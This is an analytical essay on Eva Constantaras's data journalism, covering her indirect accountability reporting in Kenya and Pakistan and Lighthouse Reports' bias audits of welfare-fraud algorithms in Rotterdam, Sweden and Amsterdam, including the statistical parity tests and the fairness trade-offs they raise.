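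Viewers responded by sending money for emergency relief. They began calling the station before the report had finished, and within hours it had set up a relief fund. Constantaras concedes in the Handbook chapter that the audience connected with the families rather than with the data, which suggested that the money would do more good elsewhere. Aid donors were closer to the intended audience. The US agency USAID invited Juma to present her findings at its Nairobi office, and in 2015 its food strategy for Kenya moved from humanitarian aid towards sustainable agriculture. The invitation shows that officials noticed her findings, but not that she changed their strategy.

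Her claim about legislation is weaker. In the GIJN article, she writes that embarrassed donors pressed the government into "passing a food security bill", but in the Handbook chapter the bill was only "introduced into the Senate". Even that version gives the broadcast a lot of credit, since Juma had taken her costings from draft policies already in parliament.

Indirect reporting also leaves the culprits unnamed. Aamir's readers learned that public money hadn't helped them, but not who took it. An official who saves face by promising a trauma centre can go on stealing. Constantaras replies that her trainees stayed safe and got results. She writes that by April 2018 several policies had changed and nobody had been pressured to stop working.

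The point about safety is stronger, although it rests on a small group over two years. A reporter who can't get the records, or wouldn't survive publishing them, doesn't really have a choice between an indirect story and an exposé. The results are much less convincing, for the reasons above, and Constantaras acknowledges that a direct exposé, the Panama Papers, led to the removal of Pakistan's prime minister.

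She doesn't apply the rule strictly either. The 2021 guide praises Dataphyte, a Nigerian outlet that pursued individual contracts until the government released more details. She also told the European Journalism Centre that Newsplex's database of people killed by the Kenyan police helped local media scrutinise those in power more safely. Her advice may be a warning against starting with the thief, especially without data.

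### Staying on the subject

"One story is not going to be enough," Constantaras said in the 2022 talk summarised in the National Press Foundation's *Accountability data journalism for an era when exposing corruption isn’t enough* (2022). She wants small newsrooms to build "evergreen" datasets on subjects such as health or education and return to them for years, rather than spend their money on a single elaborate interactive. Mariyam Suleman did this with water in Gwadar, a Pakistani port that Chinese investment is transforming, covering the shortage from the failed policies behind it to its consequences. Aamir was still writing about the highways three years after his first count. His *Balochistan’s highway needs* (2021) reports on a bus crash that killed 15 people and a meeting health officials held about road deaths the same day.

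Repeated coverage can show how a policy that looks good on paper works in practice, as it did in Afghanistan. Five years after a law against violence towards women took effect there, Pajhwok's data team obtained records of 21,000 abuse cases and found that local mediation usually sent women back to their abusers. In her chapter, Constantaras writes that a 2018 report confirmed the finding. She attributes the report to Human Rights Watch, but it came from the United Nations.

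Steady coverage isn't necessarily cheap. The 2018 Internews guidelines propose a reusable database of government records to remove financial barriers, but it requires a fellow in the newsroom for at least a year. Prizes also still reward some of the things she warns against. In her slides, she recommends "open data over flashy visualizations", but then lists "strong visual and interactive elements" among the qualities favored in the Sigma Awards, for which she helped select entries.

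Constantaras wants the results told simply, through local media that people already use. This makes sense where few people would open a news app, but local outlets can have small audiences. Internews admitted in 2018 that the Pakistani outlets that had taken up data journalism weren't nationwide mass media and had limited audiences online. That makes it less likely that their stories put much public pressure on the government.

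Constantaras also sees explanatory reporting as an answer to misinformation. She told the European Journalism Centre that false stories spread partly because journalists never explained how the economy, schools or hospitals work. Debunking them therefore isn't enough, and reporters need to fill the gap with something credible. The Internews guidelines take a similar approach to elections, with a 40-hour fact-checking course meant to shift attention from scandal to politicians' policy promises.

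The theory is reasonable, but she doesn't test it, and one of her own examples counts against it. European data journalists carefully documented how many migrants were dying in the Mediterranean, but public attitudes towards refugees hardened. She concluded that dashboards and interactive graphics weren't enough. But people may have had the facts and disagreed about what to do, in which case simpler storytelling wouldn't have changed much.

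## How to test a welfare-fraud algorithm

In March 2023 Lighthouse Reports published its test of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, the project that won Constantaras her two data journalism awards. The test is an example of algorithmic accountability reporting, which examines how automated systems make or shape decisions about people, and with what effects. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* traces the term to Nicholas Diakopoulos, an expert in computational journalism, who used it in 2014. Few newsrooms do this work, because it is slow and expensive.

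*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and four others, gives the fullest account of the test. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that helped fund the reporting, describes Gabriel Geiger as having led the wider investigation. *WIRED*'s main story, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), lists Constantaras first among five writers, which is probably why van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) cite it under her name, misspelt. Couts and Mehrotra write in *How to Investigate an Algorithm* that the investigation took dozens of people. Constantaras discussed the work on Lighthouse Reports' podcast, *Backlight*, but the published summary says only that she described the "painstaking process" of getting the code and the experiment that followed.

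### Getting the model

The team started from a claim it could test, much as Constantaras advises for any data story. Accenture, the consulting firm that built the first version of the model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes". To check that, the reporters wanted the code used to build the model, the file that calculates the scores, and the training data, meaning the past cases the model learns patterns from.

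The reporters sent more than 100 freedom of information requests (legal demands for a public body's records) in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Pulitzer Center's later *How We Did It* (2023) puts the number of countries at eight. The reporters usually began by asking an agency's press office whether the agency used machine learning, partly to find out how cooperative it would be. If it seemed unlikely to help, they asked for technical documents first and code later, because agencies can easily reject a broad request and the documents could support a story even without the code.

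Rotterdam was the most open. It had already released its source code for *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier, partial audit by Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. But the model file was missing, and the city refused to release it for about a year, arguing that fraudsters would use it to game the system. The team replied that people can hardly change most of the inputs, such as their age. That is true of age, but people can change some of the other inputs, such as how many times they email the city.

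In September 2022 an independent committee heard the team's appeal. Its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, facing possible court action, the city agreed to hand over the file. The reporters think they would never have got it if they hadn't kept talking informally with officials during the appeal.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent charts showing the distribution of each variable, but their source code contained the training records of 12,707 people, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened", reported the disclosure to its privacy officer and asked Lighthouse to delete the data.

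Lighthouse Reports moved the records to a secure location, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. It then decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication. Its stated reasons were that European data protection law has exemptions for journalism and that testing a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation was in the public interest.

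This seems defensible, though it isn't an easy case. The team later acknowledged that the data wasn't essential to the experiment, though it made the experiment more robust. Someone might also recognise an unnamed person from 315 details of their life. But officials had discussed two safer arrangements, artificial data and supervised tests in the city's own "basement", and backed out of both.

### How the model scored people

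The model took 315 inputs about each person and produced a risk score between 0 and 1, which ranked how likely the person was to be breaking welfare rules. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman. The answers led to a value at the end of a branch. Each new tree corrected for the mistakes of the trees before it, and the model combined all 500 values into the risk score.

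Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score and treated the top tenth as high risk. It typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year from the top of the list. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Caseworkers' opinions supplied 54 of the inputs. In the comment field, the system recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the notes fed into a risk score.

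### Two tests of fairness

The team ran two tests on each input. The first was for statistical parity, the condition that two groups are equally likely to get a high-risk label:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

d = 1 means a high-risk label, and G is the group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The team used the same cut-off as Rotterdam's own code, the highest tenth of scores. If 13% of a group score above that cut-off, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.3.

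A difference between women and men on this test needn't come from gender. The women in the data might be younger, for example, and the model gave young people higher scores. The second test, for controlled statistical parity, therefore compares people who are alike in their other recorded characteristics, which the formula calls C:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Real people who differ only in gender would be almost impossible to find, so the team made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Each person got one score as a man and one as a woman, and only gender could explain any difference between the two scores.

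Men were under-represented among the people flagged, at 0.90 times the overall rate, and women were over-represented, at 1.13 times. With a cut-off at the top tenth, the model flagged about 90 in every 1,000 men and 113 in every 1,000 women. Dividing 1.13 by 0.90 gives the team's result that women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be labelled high-risk.

| Comparison | People as recorded | Only this characteristic changed |
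|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Women's average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents and non-parents | Parents a little over 2 times as likely to be high risk | Parents of one child over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| Failed or passed the Dutch language requirement | Those who hadn't passed almost 2 times as likely | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Most of the gap for parents disappears in the second test, so it came largely from other characteristics that parents share. The gender gap grows, because women's other characteristics partly offset the penalty for being female. The team also repeated its tests on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones. The first test then found men slightly more likely to be rated high risk, while the second still found a penalty for women. The evidence that the model penalised being a woman is therefore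 stronger than the evidence that it sent many more women than men to investigators.

The second test would also be easy to pass, which is a good reason to run both. A city could delete gender from the inputs, and changing a person's recorded gender would then have no effect on their score, even if the model still flagged more women because of their jobs or family circumstances.

Language had a larger effect than gender. About 20 inputs measured it, and when the team changed the proficiency inputs together, the model flagged the same people 2.22 times as often with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The team treats language as a proxy, or stand-in variable, for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights similarly considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

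It is a rough proxy, though. Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, and the city pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. About half the people in the data had "0" as their native language, and the city didn't know what the code meant.

Age affected scores the most, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. *WIRED* concluded that the model's finding about young people was worthless. That is probably right for people in their early twenties, but scores fell steadily with age, and the shortage of people under 27 doesn't explain why a 40-year-old scored higher than a 60-year-old.

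The reporters also tested combinations of characteristics, some of which they chose after interviewing people the city had investigated. *WIRED* began with a typical 30-year-old man, in 16,815th place on a list where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing the man to a woman added 4,542 places. Having two children added another 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959, which brought her to 28,717, well within the range that risked investigation. These positions are estimates, because the team didn't have the real list and instead generated 30,000 random scores using the average and spread that Rotterdam had given it.

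### What the tests left open

The tests showed whom the model flagged, but not whether it was right about them. Rotterdam refused to release the results of past investigations, so the team couldn't compare error rates, such as how often the model flagged innocent women and innocent men.

Parity also ignores real differences in how often groups break the rules. If parents fail to report changes in their circumstances more often than other people, an accurate model will flag them more often and fail the test. The team acknowledges this but adds that recorded differences may partly reflect where investigators had looked before. Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and sweeps of particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. The data also labelled honest mistakes as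 "fraud".

The published descriptions of the model's accuracy don't agree very well. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the team, called it "essentially random guessing". If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, a model that is 50% better would find one in about 31%. That is better than guessing, but still a low rate for such intrusive investigations.

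### Rotterdam's reply

The team gave Rotterdam three weeks to respond, and the city largely accepted the findings. It said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, it had changed its choice of variables four times, and the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It also conceded that no version could be completely free of bias. Lighthouse later wrote, in its introduction to its Amsterdam work, that Rotterdam had never run code designed to test for bias. That is a little unfair, since the city told *WIRED* it had run similar tests, though not that particular script.

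Rotterdam had already suspended the system in 2021, before the journalists published their investigation. Outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to the Pulitzer Center. In March 2023 the city was still working on a replacement. By July 2024 it had abandoned that work because it couldn't rule out bias through information such as language skills, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The investigation may have contributed to that decision, but the register doesn't mention it. The register also says the algorithm did not use age, which contradicts the city's own evaluation of the model.

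### Spain and Sweden

Constantaras's staff page at Lighthouse Reports also lists later investigations of algorithms in Spain, Sweden and Amsterdam. Axbom, a writer on digital ethics, credits the Swedish investigation to Sascha Granberg and Gabriel Geiger.

In Spain the reporters had less technical access, so they focused on the caseworkers who used the algorithms every day. *Suspicion Machines*, Lighthouse Reports' series page, describes a secretive system "used to decide who is shirking work", which the team investigated through unpublished documents and inside sources.

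In Sweden, in November 2024, the reporters had the results of investigations but no model, the reverse of Rotterdam. The Social Insurance Agency turned down nearly all their requests for three years, including one for figures it had already published, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. They eventually got a dataset from the agency's supervisory body covering 6,129 applications from 2017 for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

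The random cases provided an estimate of how often each group made mistakes, which was missing in Rotterdam. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. Among people who had made no mistakes, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to face an investigation. The chance was small for both, since the model selected only about one application in 200.

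Whether the model seemed biased against people with a foreign background depended on the measure. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be selected as those with a Swedish background. But the model's selections were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one. Governments tend to prefer the second measure, which concerns how reliable the selections are, while civil rights groups tend to look at who is investigated.

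The agency didn't dispute the analysis. It argued that an investigation isn't a disadvantage because a human makes the final decision, although parents could wait longer for their money during one. The reporting had a clearer effect here than in Rotterdam. It prompted the Swedish data protection authority to open an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the system before the inspection ended, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency said it wanted to check whether the system complied with the EU's new AI law, and that it had no plans to bring the system back because it now received absence data from employers.

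### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, who had reviewed the Rotterdam method, objects to much of the reporting on algorithms. He thinks journalists who treat bias as a technical problem are writing for the industry, which can then offer a technical solution. Amsterdam tried such a solution, spending hundreds of thousands of euros over five years on a model called Smart Check. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, while reducing the total number of investigations and avoiding bias against vulnerable groups. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the project for *MIT Technology Review* in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

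The model used only 15 inputs, none of them gender or ethnic background. The first version nonetheless treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, as the figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
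| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It then reweighted the past cases in the training data according to the applicant's nationality and whether the case had needed investigation. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

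The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city tried the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. Lighthouse's methodology says that the city shelved the pilot in late November 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024, so the dates could both be right.

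When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the usual measures of bias at once, but a more accurate one could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse therefore goes too far when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Amsterdam didn't manage to build a model accurate enough to narrow several gaps. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects the whole approach, and its subtitle calls risk profiling "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality".

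Going back to caseworkers doesn't remove the bias. Before the pilot, Amsterdam's human process was also more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. The model replaced the caseworkers entirely during the pilot, so nobody can tell whether they would have treated those applicants more fairly.

The reporters' method of gathering evidence may be more useful to other newsrooms than the result. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the team wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the team received only the totals. This avoided the dilemma over Rotterdam's leaked records, but the reporters had to trust the officials to report the results honestly. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

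In May 2026 Lighthouse published a similar investigation in Kenya, where Constantaras had trained reporters a decade earlier. It worked with *Africa Uncensored* and *The Guardian* to rebuild a model that sets health insurance premiums by predicting household income from 43 variables, including what the home's roof is made of. The model overcharged poor people and undercharged rich ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive*. Constantaras's staff page doesn't list this investigation, and nothing published about it credits her.
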